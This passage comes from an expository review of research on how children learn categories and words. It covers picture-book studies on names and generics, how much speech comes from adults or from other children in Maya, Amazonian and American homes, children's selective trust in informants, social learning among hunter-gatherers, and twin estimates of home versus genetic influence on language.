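| Associated thing | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Names raised the number of same-category choices by about 1.9 for both animals and artefacts. The experimenter didn't explain anything or repeat the names when asking the question.

Many of the mistakes that children made without names were probably about which kind of animal was pictured, rather than about insides. Gelman and colleagues also had children name the pictures, and the pages on which children gave the wrong pair the same name were largely the pages on which they chose the wrong picture (the correlation was 0.87). A child who says that the bird has the same stuff inside as the bat may well think that both are bats. She would then be right that animals of the same kind have the same insides,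 but wrong about which kind the bird belongs to. When a parent says "that one's a bird", she can correct that mistake and infer that the animal has the same insides as other birds.

The wording of the question didn't reliably change how often children chose the other bat. So their answers don't show that they had special beliefs about insides, rather than just a sense of which pictures belonged together.

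In a stricter test, researchers teach a child a new fact and ask what else it is true of. In 1986, Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman told preschoolers one fact about a flamingo and a different fact about a bat, then asked which was true of a blackbird that looked more like the bat. Children tended to choose the flamingo's fact, because the flamingo and the blackbird were both called birds. Gelman and John Coley later ran a similar test on two-year-olds, using odd-looking animals such as a dodo. When the children heard that the dodo was a bird, they expected it to have properties they knew from ordinary birds, but without the name they went by its looks. If names work like this, a parent who calls a dodo a bird tells the child a good deal about it in one word, provided the child already knows something about birds.

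### Is a name just one more feature?

Sloutsky has a simpler explanation for why children would choose the flamingo's fact. He thinks young children treat a name as a feature of the object, like its colour or shape, and extend facts to whatever is most similar overall. Suppose the blackbird in the picture shares six of ten visible features with the bat and four with the flamingo. If the name counts as much as three more features, the flamingo matches on seven of thirteen and the bat on six. The child picks the flamingo without any idea that birds are a kind of thing with a common nature.

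Ferguson and Waxman answer that other sounds should then work as well as names. Tones that infants hear with every dinosaur are a shared feature too, but they didn't help. The familiarity of speech could explain that. But in their second year, children take a new noun to pick out a category and a new adjective to pick out a property such as colour or texture, even when both words go with the objects equally often. This difference is harder to explain. Gelman and Waxman (2009), in *Response to Sloutsky*, argue more generally that children's theories about the world cannot emerge from associations alone.

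These objections are strongest for children who already know some grammar. For infants, the two accounts are harder to separate. Althaus and Westermann mention a neural network that treats names as features and still reproduces an experiment in which a single name led infants to merge two groups of animals into one. They take a position between the two accounts. They think the name changes how much weight an infant gives to each visual difference, but that nobody has shown that a ten-month-old understands it as a name *for* something. The brain recordings of nine-month-olds also fit both accounts, since an infant might have remembered the sound of the name as a feature of each object.

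When a parent talks about a blackbird, the two accounts predict much the same result, which is that the child will expect it to be like other birds. They differ on what she would do with a name that plainly conflicts with what she knows about animals, and on whether she thinks birds are alike for a reason.

### What mothers say over a picture book

Parents could tell children the reason. To find out whether they do, Gelman and colleagues filmed 46 mothers reading the team's picture books with their children, who were 20 or 35 months old. The team recorded what the mothers said and the order in which they pointed at things.

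Besides naming the pictures, the mothers often linked two of them by pointing from one to the other or mentioning both. They did this most for two animals of the same kind, such as the two bats. They also used generics, again more for animals than for artefacts. But they said very little about hidden properties, or about what a child could infer about one member of a category from another. A mother might say that bats live in caves, but she would seldom say that two animals are both bats because of what is inside them.

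Part of the difference between animals and artefacts may come from the pictures. Adults rated the animals as more alike overall than the artefacts, and the two animals of one kind stood out from the third a little more than the two artefacts of one kind did. Two animals that look alike are easier to link, regardless of what a mother believes about that kind of animal.

In a commentary published with Gelman and colleagues' study, Frank Keil suggests that mothers leave out the explanations because children show very quickly what they don't want to hear, and most parents adjust. He describes two academics who kept explaining. When their two-year-old said "Jump" as a grasshopper went by, they told him that it had actually hopped, using muscles in its legs, and that muscles contract. Then they argued over how to define "contract". When the child ran off to a stream, they followed and started explaining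 the molecular nature of water.

By about age two and a half, according to Gelman and colleagues, children expect members of a category to share properties that nobody can see. They can't have learned this from explicit lessons if they hardly get any.

### "Bats live in caves"

Generics might fill the gap. A child who hears "bats live in caves" can apply the sentence to bats that aren't in the book. She may also learn from the form of the sentence. If she keeps hearing more general statements about bats, ducks and fish than about cups and chairs, she could conclude that animals of one kind have a lot in common, including things no one has mentioned, such as their insides.

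Generics also allow exceptions. People who know that penguins don't fly still accept "Birds fly", so a child can keep believing it after she meets a penguin. For the same reason, she can't tell from the sentence whether a penguin is a bird.

However, the picture-book study recorded what mothers said, not what their children learned. Mothers might use more generics for animals because animals of one kind have more in common than chairs do, and their children could notice this for themselves. Deaf children who invent their own signs also produce generics, so children probably don't need their parents' generics to start thinking about kinds.

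Gergely Csibra and György Gergely have proposed, in their theory of "natural pedagogy", that infants are born expecting what people deliberately show them to be true of a whole kind. Eye contact and pointing could then teach children about kinds as much as speech does, even before they understand sentences. Suppose a mother catches her baby's eye, says the baby's name and points to a robin pulling at a worm. The baby would take this as information about robins, or birds, in general, not just about that one.

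Some experiments with beeps seem to support this. Pomiechowska and colleagues describe infants who watched one adult answer another in beeps and could then use beeps to form new categories, as if they had understood that beeps were used to communicate. But Chan and colleagues got infants to group dinosaurs while hearing beeps by playing them the beeps beforehand, without any conversation. Familiarity might therefore explain the earlier result as well.

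Ferguson and Waxman object that every infant in the "blick" experiment heard a person speak, which should have been enough of a teaching signal, but only those who heard a noun formed the category. This is a fair objection to the idea that all such signals are equal, but 12-month-olds in the later experiment succeeded with phrases that contained no name, which weakens the objection somewhat. Both experiments also tested only whether infants grouped pictures. The more interesting part of the theory is that infants extend a fact about one bird, such as what robins eat, to other birds because someone deliberately showed it to them. Testing this requires an experiment in which an adult shows infants a fact.

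### Does it have to be a parent?

In most of the experiments on infants, the parents said nothing. Parents who held their babies during the dinosaur and fish experiments wore opaque glasses and were told not to talk, while the babies heard recorded phrases. The infants in Althaus and Westermann's study heard a recording of a stranger saying "geepee" and "boota". So a name can affect how an infant groups things even when it comes from a recorded stranger instead of a parent.

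The studies of natural conversation can't show that parents are special, because they compared mothers only with other mothers. Gelman and colleagues didn't film fathers, grandparents or older sisters reading the same books. Keil asks whether college students who had never spent time with children would read like the mothers or like the couple with the grasshopper. He also suggests asking people to read to a video camera for a child to watch later. If experienced parents explained more without a child there to fidget, that would suggest that the child's behavior shapes much of what she hears.

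Parents have the practical advantage of knowing that their daughter calls geese "duck" and being there when she does it. A childminder or a six-year-old brother might know this too, though the brother may not have the patience to show her what a goose is.

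## Do children learn words more from adults or from other children?

In some places, other children talk to toddlers more than mothers do. The psychologist Laura Shneidman recorded toddlers in a Yucatec Maya village in Mexico and in Chicago. *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019) reports that in her recordings at about 13 months, roughly 65% of the sentences addressed to the Mayan children came from other children and 24% from their mothers. In Chicago, about 1% came from other children and 87% from mothers.

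Child-directed speech is anything a person says to the child, whether the speaker is an adult or another child. Overheard speech is what people say to each other within the child's hearing. Researchers have measured both in several small communities. In *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) recorded ten children in southern Mexico. In *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, Schick and Stoll (2025) recorded twelve Shipibo-Konibo children in the Peruvian Amazon. The table gives hourly amounts, with Shneidman's figures in the first two rows.

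| Children | Speech to the child | Overheard speech | Share of speech to the child that came from other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 14 months | 605 utterances | 341 utterances | 1% |
| Yucatec Maya, 13 months | 55 utterances | 220 utterances | 65% |
| Tseltal Maya, 2 months to 3 years | 3.6 minutes | 21.1 minutes | 19% |
| Shipibo-Konibo, 1 to 4 years | 3.9 minutes | 16.3 minutes | 46% |

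An utterance in Tseltal lasts about a second, so 55 utterances take roughly a minute. The difference between Chicago and the Yucatec village shrank as the children grew. At about age two, the children in the village heard 228 utterances an hour addressed to them, and the Chicago children heard 652.

These amounts depend a lot on how researchers count. Cristia and colleagues used 43,903 spot observations of the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, to estimate that people spend less than a minute per daylight hour talking to a child under four. But the observers recorded only one listener for each speaker, so anything said to a group of children didn't count. Casillas and colleagues mention that audio recordings of Tsimane children gave an estimate of up to 4.8 minutes.

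In the Tseltal community, adults supplied about 81% of the speech to the child, and nearly all of those adults were women. Casillas and colleagues had expected most of it to come from other children, as in the Yucatec community. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* (Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2024) compared 69 children in five language groups, from North American cities to Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea. Women talked to the children most in all five groups. Men and other children talked to them less in North America than elsewhere.

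The pattern can also change within a few years. Padilla-Iglesias, Woodward and colleagues (2021), in *Changing language input following market integration in a Yucatec Mayan community*, compared infants recorded in the same villages about six years apart. In 2007, other children addressed 347 utterances an hour to an infant, and her main caregiver addressed 100. By 2013 the other children's figure had fallen to 166, and adults hadn't made up the difference. Older children could by then attend secondary school in their own village, which may have left them less time to look after infants. (The 2007 total is about twice Shneidman's figure for two-year-olds in the same community, another reason not to lean on exact amounts.)

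### Two field studies that seem to disagree

In 2012, Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow compared what Yucatec Mayan children heard at 24 months with the words they knew at 35 months. Children knew more words if people had addressed a greater variety of words to them, and Casillas and colleagues report that this held particularly for words from adults. The children heard far more speech from other children than from adults, but speech from other children did not predict their later vocabulary. Neither did the amount of overheard speech.

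Schick and Stoll seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In Shipibo-Konibo villages, older children look after younger ones, often in large groups with little adult supervision. The researchers recorded each of twelve children for whole days, every three and a half months, and transcribed one hour from each day, 53 hours in all. They counted how often the child said each word and how often other people said it in the same hour. They classed anyone aged 12 or under as a child.

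They then calculated the correlation between the two counts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more often a child heard a word, the more often she used it, without exception, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Child's age | Adults' speech to the child | Children's speech to the child | Overheard from adults | Overheard from children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–23 months | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
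| 24–35 months | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 36–47 months | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 48–58 months | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

From the age of two, the children's words matched those of other children more closely than those of adults, both in speech to the child and in overheard speech. Before two, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. When Schick and Stoll combined speech from adults and children, speech to the child matched the child's own words better than overheard speech did at every age. Among one-year-olds, the figure was 0.50 for speech to the child and 0.10 for overheard speech, which was hardly related to what these children said.

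The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Suppose a two-year-old spends an afternoon chasing ducks with her brother. He says "duck" forty times and she says it thirty times. Her aunt names a duck, a heron, a vulture and an owl, once each. The girl's word counts will match her brother's much better than her aunt's. But she may have known "duck" for a year. If so, and if she still remembers "heron" and "owl" at her next birthday, she learned two words from her aunt and none from her brother.

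A correlation within one day also can't separate learning from doing things together. Two children playing with the same ball will both talk about it, even if neither learns anything from the other, while adults nearby may be talking about something else. A child can also influence what other children say. If a girl shouts "duck" and her brother answers "that's not a duck", she has raised his count for the word. Both effects would make children's speech look like a better source of words than adults' speech, probably more so as a child gets older and spends more time in games. Schick and Stoll accept that their findings are not direct evidence of learning. They argue that speech so similar to a child's own should be easy for her to learn from, which is plausible but needs a separate test.

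The Yucatec study comes closer to showing where children's words come from, because it measured vocabulary eleven months later. But it was small, and parents who use many different words may have children who would have learned quickly anyway, a problem twin studies can help with. The vocabulary test also required children to point to the picture that matched a word. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) object in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* that this may feel unnatural to a child whom adults seldom question. A child used to talking with adults could then score higher without knowing more words, which would produce the link with adults' speech that Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow found.

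There is some evidence that adults add more to a two-year-old's vocabulary than other children do, and good evidence that two-year-olds talk like other children. A better study would track when a child first says each new word and who had been using it before then.

### Greetings that nobody says to a baby

Foushee and Srinivasan asked whether infants need to be spoken to directly to learn words. Many psychologists have thought they do. Foushee and Srinivasan quote Roberta Golinkoff and colleagues, who wrote that "there are no data to suggest that overheard speech promotes language learning" when children are first learning language. Laboratory experiments had shown that toddlers can learn a word from a conversation between other people. But in most of those experiments the speakers repeated a single word many times, often while pointing at the thing it named, which people seldom do in ordinary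 conversation.

Tseltal infants spend most of the day in a sling on their mother's back. People rarely speak to them, but they are close to nearly every conversation their mother has. Foushee and Srinivasan tested 21 infants aged 5 to 15 months, none of whom could walk yet. Each sat on the mother's lap in a felt tent, facing two screens that showed different pictures, such as a baby and some corn. The mother kept her eyes closed and repeated aloud a sentence she heard through headphones, which named one of the pictures.

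The researchers took the share of time an infant looked at the baby after the mother named the baby, and subtracted the share after she named the corn. An infant who looked at the baby 60% of the time after hearing "baby" and 45% after hearing "corn" would score 0.15. The subtraction corrects for the possibility that infants like looking at babies whichever word they hear. A score reliably above zero suggests that the infant understands at least one of the words.

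The average score across eight pairs of common nouns was 0.11, and 17 of the 21 infants scored above zero. Foushee and Srinivasan compared their results with those from an earlier American study that used a similar task.

| Age | Tseltal infants | American infants |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest (5–9 months; 6–9 in the American study) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 10–13 months | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 14–16 months | 0.25 | 0.29 |

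The two studies used different words and pictures, and there were only a few Tseltal infants in each age group, so we can't tell from the table which infants knew more. But the Tseltal infants were not obviously behind, and we would expect them to be if vocabulary depended heavily on how much people talked to them.

The children could still have learned these nouns from the speech directed to them. At 3.6 minutes an hour, they would hear about 36 minutes of it in a ten-hour day. This speech comes in bursts. Casillas and colleagues found that during the minutes when children were exchanging sounds or words with someone, people spoke to them at a rate of 13 minutes an hour.

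The second experiment dealt with this objection by using greetings. Tseltal adults greet each other with respectful terms that depend on the other person's sex and age. Nobody greets a baby with them, so an infant who understands one must have overheard it. The screens showed two faces, such as an old woman and a young man, and the mother repeated a greeting that suited one of them.

This looks like a hard test, because two faces are more alike than a cookie and a banana. English-learning infants under 18 months who hear "cookie" don't look more at a cookie than at a banana, presumably because the two are too closely related. Still, the average score was 0.14, about the same as for the nouns, and 11 of 15 infants scored above zero. With so few infants, that average was not statistically significant by the researchers' main tests. A second analysis, which included 21 infants and more of the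 trials, found a highly significant increase of about 30% in the odds of looking at the right face after the greeting.

The second analysis probably makes the result look more certain than it is. It counted looking time in slices of a fiftieth of a second, and an infant looking at a face in one slice will almost always still be looking at it in the next, so the thousands of slices from 21 infants are not independent observations. There were also only four greetings, in two pairs, and an infant could tell the faces in each pair apart by either age or sex.

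Even so, the greetings are the best evidence that infants can learn the meaning of a word that nobody has addressed to them. If the result holds up, infants can learn some words without direct teaching, or the eye contact and pointing that the theory of natural pedagogy emphasises. But overhearing may not work as well as being spoken to. Tseltal greetings are loud and frequent, with a distinctive melody, and the person being greeted is present, whereas adults may talk about birds when none are in sight.

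Tseltal children also start talking on time, at least by rough measures. All five children aged 14 months or over in Casillas and colleagues' recordings were putting words together. *Early language experience in a Papuan community* (2021), by the same researchers, reports no delay on Rossel Island either, though infants there hear only about 3 minutes an hour of speech addressed to them, and 36 minutes of speech between other people. However, these measures only cover when children begin to babble, say words and combine them, so a child could reach every milestone on time and still know half as many words as another child.

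Children may learn to use whichever kind of speech they get. Shneidman told Scientific American that in her preliminary data, American children remembered new information better when it was addressed to them than when they overheard it, while Mayan children remembered it either way. American children may ignore overheard speech because they have found that people tell them anything important directly, whereas Mayan children would miss most of what people say if they ignored it.

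### Older siblings and classmates

*Beyond adult speech* (Bulgarelli, 2026) reviews evidence that later-born children have smaller early vocabularies than first-borns. In Wordbank, a database of checklists that parents fill in, the difference for children learning American English appears at 14 months and lasts until at least 30 months. This suggests that other children are not excellent teachers of words, since having an older brother or sister should otherwise help.

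Parents with three children may notice fewer of the youngest one's words, which would exaggerate the difference. Later-borns also share their parents' attention, so an older brother can reduce how much adults say to the baby even if his own speech does no harm. This makes birth order a poor measure of what children learn from each other.

Results for individual words are more mixed. Bulgarelli compared the age at which half of first-borns and half of later-borns understood each of 244 words. First-borns understood 59 words earlier, including "bird" and "quack quack". Later-borns understood 48 earlier, including "cookie", "slide", "me" and "you". The other 137 showed no difference. Later-borns may understand "me" and "you" earlier because they overhear their parents talking to a sibling, and so hear "you" refer to someone other than themselves. First-borns may get more time alone with an adult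 and a picture book, which could explain why they understand "bird" earlier, but Bulgarelli didn't test this.

The other child's language skills seem to matter. Bulgarelli cites a study in which three-year-olds had larger vocabularies if their older siblings had better language skills. In another, four-year-olds in preschool spoke and understood language better when their classmates had stronger skills. Neither finding proves that one child taught the other. Siblings share parents and genes, and children in a class of fluent speakers may also have a better teacher or come from families who read more.

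Bulgarelli doesn't give the size of these sibling and classmate effects, but does report that, across many studies, the correlation between adults' speech and children's language is about 0.30 at home and 0.11 at school. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences in children's language that is associated with adults' speech, which is about 9% at home and 1% at school. Other children could account for much of the rest, but so could genes, measurement error or how much each child attends to what she hears.

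Schick, Daum and Stoll (2025), in *Input to the Language Learning Infant*, played speech to infants in Peru and Switzerland. Both groups paid more attention to overheard speech from children than from adults, and the Swiss infants paid as much attention to other children's speech as to adults' speech addressed to a child. This may be partly because children have high voices and draw out their words, much as adults do when they talk to babies.

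But interesting speech may also be harder to understand. Bulgarelli describes experiments in which two-and-a-half-year-olds recognised words less accurately from children their own age than from adults. Toddlers do better with seven-year-old speakers. A six-year-old brother may therefore be a more useful source of words than a two-year-old classmate, and studies that group all "other children" together could miss this.

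Researchers know less about the speech children hear from other children, partly because they have seldom recorded it. In CHILDES, the largest collection of recordings of children talking, only 6% of the children have any recordings that include a sibling, and only 4% of the recordings include a peer or an unrelated child.

### What else would she call a bird?

All these studies measure words, and none tests whether a child's category matches the adult one. A girl who says "bird" as often as her brother might be using it for bats, and a parent who ticks "bird" on a checklist doesn't report whether the child would apply the word to a penguin.

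The looking experiments avoid difficult cases by design. Foushee and Srinivasan used only photographs that all nine adults they consulted named in the same way. This is a sensible way to test whether an infant knows the word for a sheep, but it leaves out the odd-looking animals that would show where her category ends, so she could pass even if she treats every woolly thing as a sheep.

The person a child learns a word from could affect which things she applies it to, even if it doesn't affect how many words she learns. A three-year-old who calls every bird "duck" may pass that use on to his baby sister. If she then picked out the duck from a duck, a cup and a shoe on a vocabulary test, she would be credited with knowing the word. Her mother might also call a goose a "duck" to suit the child. To find out whether her brother or her mother brings her closer to adult usage, researchers would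 need to record what each says about particular animals, then test her on those animals and on new ones.

In the Yucatec villages, Spanish went from about 21% of the speech addressed to infants to about 67% between 2007 and 2013, according to Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues, while overheard speech remained mostly Maya. Some of the adults they interviewed thought that children have to be taught Spanish but can pick up Maya by listening. An infant there may now hear the Spanish word for a bird mainly when people talk to her and the Maya word mainly when they talk to each other. We could not tell from a vocabulary count whether she uses both words for the same animals.

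## Whom do children believe, and who passes on knowledge of animals?

If a girl's brother calls a goose a "duck" and her mother calls it a "goose", the name she keeps may depend more on which of them she believes than on how much each of them talks. Jaswal and Neely (2006), in *Adults Don't Always Know Best*, showed 58 three- and four-year-olds a film of a woman and a girl about the children's age. The two first named four familiar objects, such as a shoe. Some children heard both name the objects correctly but with different words ("shoe" and "sneaker"), while others heard one or both make obvious mistakes, such as calling the shoe a "glass". Then the woman and the girl gave different made-up names to each of four unfamiliar objects, such as a paint roller, and an experimenter asked the child what to call it.

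The last column of the table shows how far the children's average choice was from chance, in standard deviations.

| Who had named the familiar objects correctly | Children | Whose new names they preferred | Strength of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 14 | The woman's | 0.59 |
| Only the woman | 14 | The woman's | 1.36 |
| Only the girl | 15 | The girl's | 1.21 |
| Neither | 15 | No clear preference | – |

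So the children believed the adult by default, but four mistakes by the adult were enough to make them prefer a girl their own age. When both had been wrong, 4 of the 15 children said at least three times out of four that neither new name was right.

The experiment made the mistakes easy to notice. After each familiar object, the experimenter paused the film, asked whether anyone had "said something wrong" and corrected the child if necessary. Children don't normally get this help when they hear people name animals. The woman was also a stranger, whereas a mother has a long record of naming familiar objects correctly.

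Children trust even a familiar adult less when she makes mistakes. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, found that four- and five-year-olds' trust in a familiar teacher rose if she had been more accurate than another informant and fell if she had been less accurate. The loss of trust was greatest among the five-year-olds. Children also consider how confident a speaker is, but Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that between four and five, they increasingly preferred a hesitant speaker who had been right to a confident one who had been wrong.

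Even two-year-olds may be selective about whom they learn from. *Knowing How You Know* describes an experiment by Koenig and Woodward in which an adult named familiar objects either correctly or wrongly, then taught 24-month-olds a new word. When a second adult used the word, only the children taught by an accurate speaker understood it. But perhaps the other children just stopped listening to a person who said strange things, rather than judging how reliable that person was.

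Whom children choose to ask also depends on the subject. When VanderBorght and Jaswal gave 65 children aged three to five the choice, they tended to ask an adult about food and another child about toys.

Suppose a three-year-old sees a penguin at the zoo. Her father calls it a bird and her six-year-old brother calls it a fish. Based on these experiments, we would expect her to side with her father, unless he has been making mistakes or she thinks children know more about animals. We can't tell from results about food and toys whether she would think that, and a brother who can name twenty dinosaurs might well seem the expert. She can also see the penguin for herself. *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal* notes that preschoolers prefer their mother's word to a stranger's when they can't work out a new object's name by looking at it, so a mother's authority may count for less when the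 animal looks like something else.

A child can judge whether people name things correctly only by the words she already knows. All the children in the film experiment knew what a shoe was, but a two-year-old who calls every bird "duck" will think her mother is wrong to call a goose "goose" and her brother is right to call it "duck". If she trusts whoever has seemed right before, she might at first trust the person who shares her mistake.

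### Who taught you to hunt?

Children in hunting and gathering societies have to learn a lot about animals and plants. In a study published in 1986, Barry Hewlett and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza asked 72 Aka, who hunt and gather in the forests of the Central African Republic, how they had learned 50 skills. Forty were adults, 16 were adolescents and 16 were children aged 7 to 12. According to Little and Lancy's *How do Children become Workers?*, 81% named a parent when asked who had shown them a skill.

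Researchers who watch children get a very different answer. In *Who teaches children to forage?*, Lew-Levy, Kissler and colleagues (2020) followed 35 Hadza children in Tanzania and 38 BaYaka children in the Republic of Congo, aged 3 to 18, for nearly four hours each on average. They alternated between watching for 30 seconds and writing for 30 seconds. They counted it as teaching if someone changed what they were doing to help another person learn, for example by demonstrating a skill, correcting a mistake or setting a task. Adults were within sight or earshot of the Hadza children 57% of the time and of the BaYaka children 69% of the time, yet only 25% of the teaching of foraging skills was between an adult and a child, and the rest was between children.

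The count includes teaching that a child gave as well as teaching she received, so it doesn't show that children get three quarters of their lessons from other children. For example, a 15-year-old who spends the morning correcting younger cousins adds to the children's share without learning anything herself.

Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, reexamined observations of 50 Aka and 36 BaYaka children and adolescents and classified each observation by whom the child or adolescent was learning from. Hewlett had also interviewed the Aka in the 1980s.

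| Learners | Parents | Grandparents | Other adults | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aka, middle childhood | 14% | 2% | 27% | 56% |
| Aka, adolescence | 14% | 0% | 58% | 28% |
| BaYaka, middle childhood | 11% | 1% | 14% | 74% |
| BaYaka, adolescence | 5% | 0% | 9% | 86% |

The two groups aren't directly comparable because the Aka figures include learning by watching and cover all skills and knowledge, while the BaYaka figures cover only the teaching of subsistence skills. The last row is also doubtful. Using a statistical model that accounted for who was living in each camp, Lew-Levy and colleagues estimated that adults taught older BaYaka children more than they taught younger ones, though they warn that their data were sparse. Still, the figure for parents is far below 81% in all four rows.

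About half of what younger Aka children learned from other children came from siblings, cousins and other close relatives. A brother, for example, may be passing on what his father taught him.

Children first hear a word for birds as babies, so these children are also rather old for our purposes. Hewlett and colleagues report that parents did 71% of the teaching that Aka infants received. They describe three stages common among hunter-gatherers. Until about age 4, children stay close to their parents. From about 5 to 12 they spend their days in mixed-age playgroups, and as adolescents they go to adults outside the family to learn harder skills such as spear hunting. If this pattern holds, parents could provide the first names for animals, while older children provide much of the later knowledge about where birds nest and how to catch them.

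### Why interviews and observation disagree

The disagreement is between studies of the same peoples, as a team led by the same anthropologist also interviewed the Hadza and the BaYaka. In *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers* (2021), 88 Hadza and 70 BaYaka aged 6 to 65 said how they had learned tasks such as digging tubers and collecting honey. The researchers estimated that when people had learned a task from someone else, they had learned it from a parent or grandparent at least 94% of the time and from other children about 1% of the time or less.

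Some of this gap comes from the method. The researchers wanted one name for each task, and if someone named a father and an uncle, they counted only the father. They also asked about adults' work. Baka children in Cameroon say they learned from other children when asked about hunting rats, which only children do.

Memory also affects whom people credit with teaching them. A middle-aged man who says his father taught him to hunt may be thinking of the first time he held a spear rather than the years he practised with friends. Hewlett and colleagues report that 80% of 50 Chabu men in Ethiopia said they had learned spear hunting from their fathers, whereas only 14% of 28 adolescents named their fathers when asked whom they preferred to hunt with. The two groups answered different questions, so both could be telling the truth.

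But distant memories can't be the whole explanation, because children also name their parents. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports that BaYaka children and adolescents overwhelmingly said they had learned to share from their parents. They may be right about sharing, or, as the interview team suggests about foraging, they may not think of what happens in a playgroup as learning.

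People may also describe how learning ought to happen. Little and Lancy report that the Asabano, a group of about 300 people in Papua New Guinea, spoke enthusiastically in interviews about their own teaching. One man, Mandex, said of carving arrows, "my father taught me and I taught Jim." His son Jim said he had worked it out by trial and error, and he sometimes sat watching old men carve. Outside interviews, the same adults said children were "unable to listen" to instruction. When a six-year-old began planting corn beside his parents, they sent him away to play.

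Asabano boys learned to hunt lizards, rats and birds with other boys. The older ones decided where to go and did the killing, while the younger ones followed and watched. Men seldom took boys hunting because boys were slow and noisy.

Little and Lancy trace the interview answers to church and school. Pastors told parents to teach their children, and one acted out how to show a child to plant sweet potatoes, digging an imaginary hole and telling the child to do the same. A father acted out nearly the same scene in an interview. This explanation is convincing for the Asabano, but it may not account for the Aka interviews, which are much older, or for the BaYaka, since few BaYaka adults had been to school.

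Observation also has weaknesses. Four daytime hours are a small part of a childhood, and Hewlett and colleagues note that hunter-gatherer parents, who sleep beside their children until about the age of ten, may pass on knowledge at night. Counting episodes gives a brother's twentieth correction of a digging stick the same weight as a father's only remark about a snake. The remark may teach more, because children remember especially well which animals are dangerous.

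Observation is the better guide to who children of 5 to 12 learn from, since a method in which other children get only 1% of the credit must have missed something. Neither method provides much evidence about who teaches children names. In the 2021 interviews, people identified mammals from drawings in a field guide, but the researchers asked only who had taught them tasks, not who had taught them names. The nearest evidence is an earlier observational study of the Aka by Boyette and Hewlett, which Lew-Levy and colleagues summarise. Most of the teaching in that study concerned ecological knowledge, and children taught each other about as often as adults taught them. Children can pass on categories that matter. *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* describes six-year-old twins who already knew which mushrooms to pick, with a younger girl watching them.

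### Harris's theory of peer groups

The psychologist Judith Rich Harris (not the Harris who tested children's trust in teachers) thought that other children matter more than parents everywhere, not only in forest camps. In *Where Is the Child's Environment?* (1995), she argued that parents have no important long-term effects on a child's personality. In her "group socialization theory", children learn separately how to behave in each setting. Outside the home, they identify with a group of other children and take on its ways. Culture passes to the next generation through these groups, she argued, not through a child's relationship with one parent.

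On this theory, a girl might use her family's word for a goose at the dinner table and her friends' word everywhere else. She would presumably keep the word her friends use.

In the Edge interview *Children Don't Do Things Half Way*, Harris called her theory of personality "still largely untested". She later told Scientific American that group socialization theory was incomplete, but that it explained well how children become socialised. Its account of socialisation is the part that matters for concepts, because a concept of a bird is part of a culture and not of a personality.

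Some parts of culture do seem to come from parents. For *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues gave the same questions to biology students, their parents and two of their friends. The students resembled their parents more than their friends, with correlations of 0.57 for religion and 0.32 for politics. Resemblance to friends would have been hard to interpret anyway, because people choose friends who are like them. In *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, Harris accepts that many people influence a child, but each only within their own domain. This could explain the resemblance in religion, which families practise together.

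Vocabulary is a better test because children use words both at home and with friends. If Harris is right, the home should have little lasting effect on vocabulary.

### What twins show about the home

Talkative parents may also pass on genes that make their children quick to learn words. Comparing twins helps to separate the effects of genes from those of the home. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Let $h^2$ be the share of the differences between children that is due to genes, and $c^2$ the share due to surroundings that make twins alike. Then the correlation between twins' scores should be

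$$r_{\text{identical}} = h^2 + c^2, \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2,$$

and therefore

$$c^2 = 2\,r_{\text{fraternal}} - r_{\text{identical}}.$$

Suppose identical twins' scores correlate at 0.90 and fraternal twins' at 0.75. Halving the genetic resemblance lowers the correlation by 0.15, so the full resemblance must account for 0.30 of the identical twins' correlation. Their shared environment accounts for the other 0.60. The 0.10 by which their correlation falls short of 1 reflects whatever makes identical twins differ, including errors in the test. Researchers now fit more elaborate models, but the reasoning is the same.

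Those made-up correlations give estimates close to the real ones for small children. *The Genetic Architecture of Oral Language, Reading Fluency, and Reading Comprehension* (Tosto, Hayiou-Thomas and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier results from the Twins Early Development Study, which has followed thousands of pairs of British twins born between 1994 and 1996. The first two columns give approximate estimates for spoken language, and the third gives the remainder.

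| Age | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 12 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

*Language Impairment From 4 to 12 Years* gives similar figures for vocabulary and grammar in young preschool children, with about two thirds of the differences due to the shared environment and a quarter to genes. The exact numbers depend on the tests and the analysis. Tosto and colleagues estimate the genetic share at 27% at age 7, 47% at 12 and 55% at 16. In a separate international study they cite, the genetic share of differences in vocabulary rose from 29% before kindergarten to 57% in fourth grade.

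Genes matter more as children gain experience, possibly because older children have more say in what they do. A girl who likes words can find books for herself, whereas a two-year-old hears whatever the people around her say.

Part of the change may come from how researchers measured language. When the twins were small, the British study used parents' reports of their vocabulary and grammar, but at 12 the twins took tests online. A parent who ticks off words generously will probably do so for both twins, which makes them look more alike than they are and inflates the estimate of the shared environment's influence at the early ages. The estimate will also be too high if parents resemble each other genetically in ways that affect language, because fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant variation. It will be too low if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal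 twins and this affects how they learn to talk. Twins may also not be typical, since *Twins and their singleton siblings differ in language, cognition, and social-emotional development* reports differences even within the same families.

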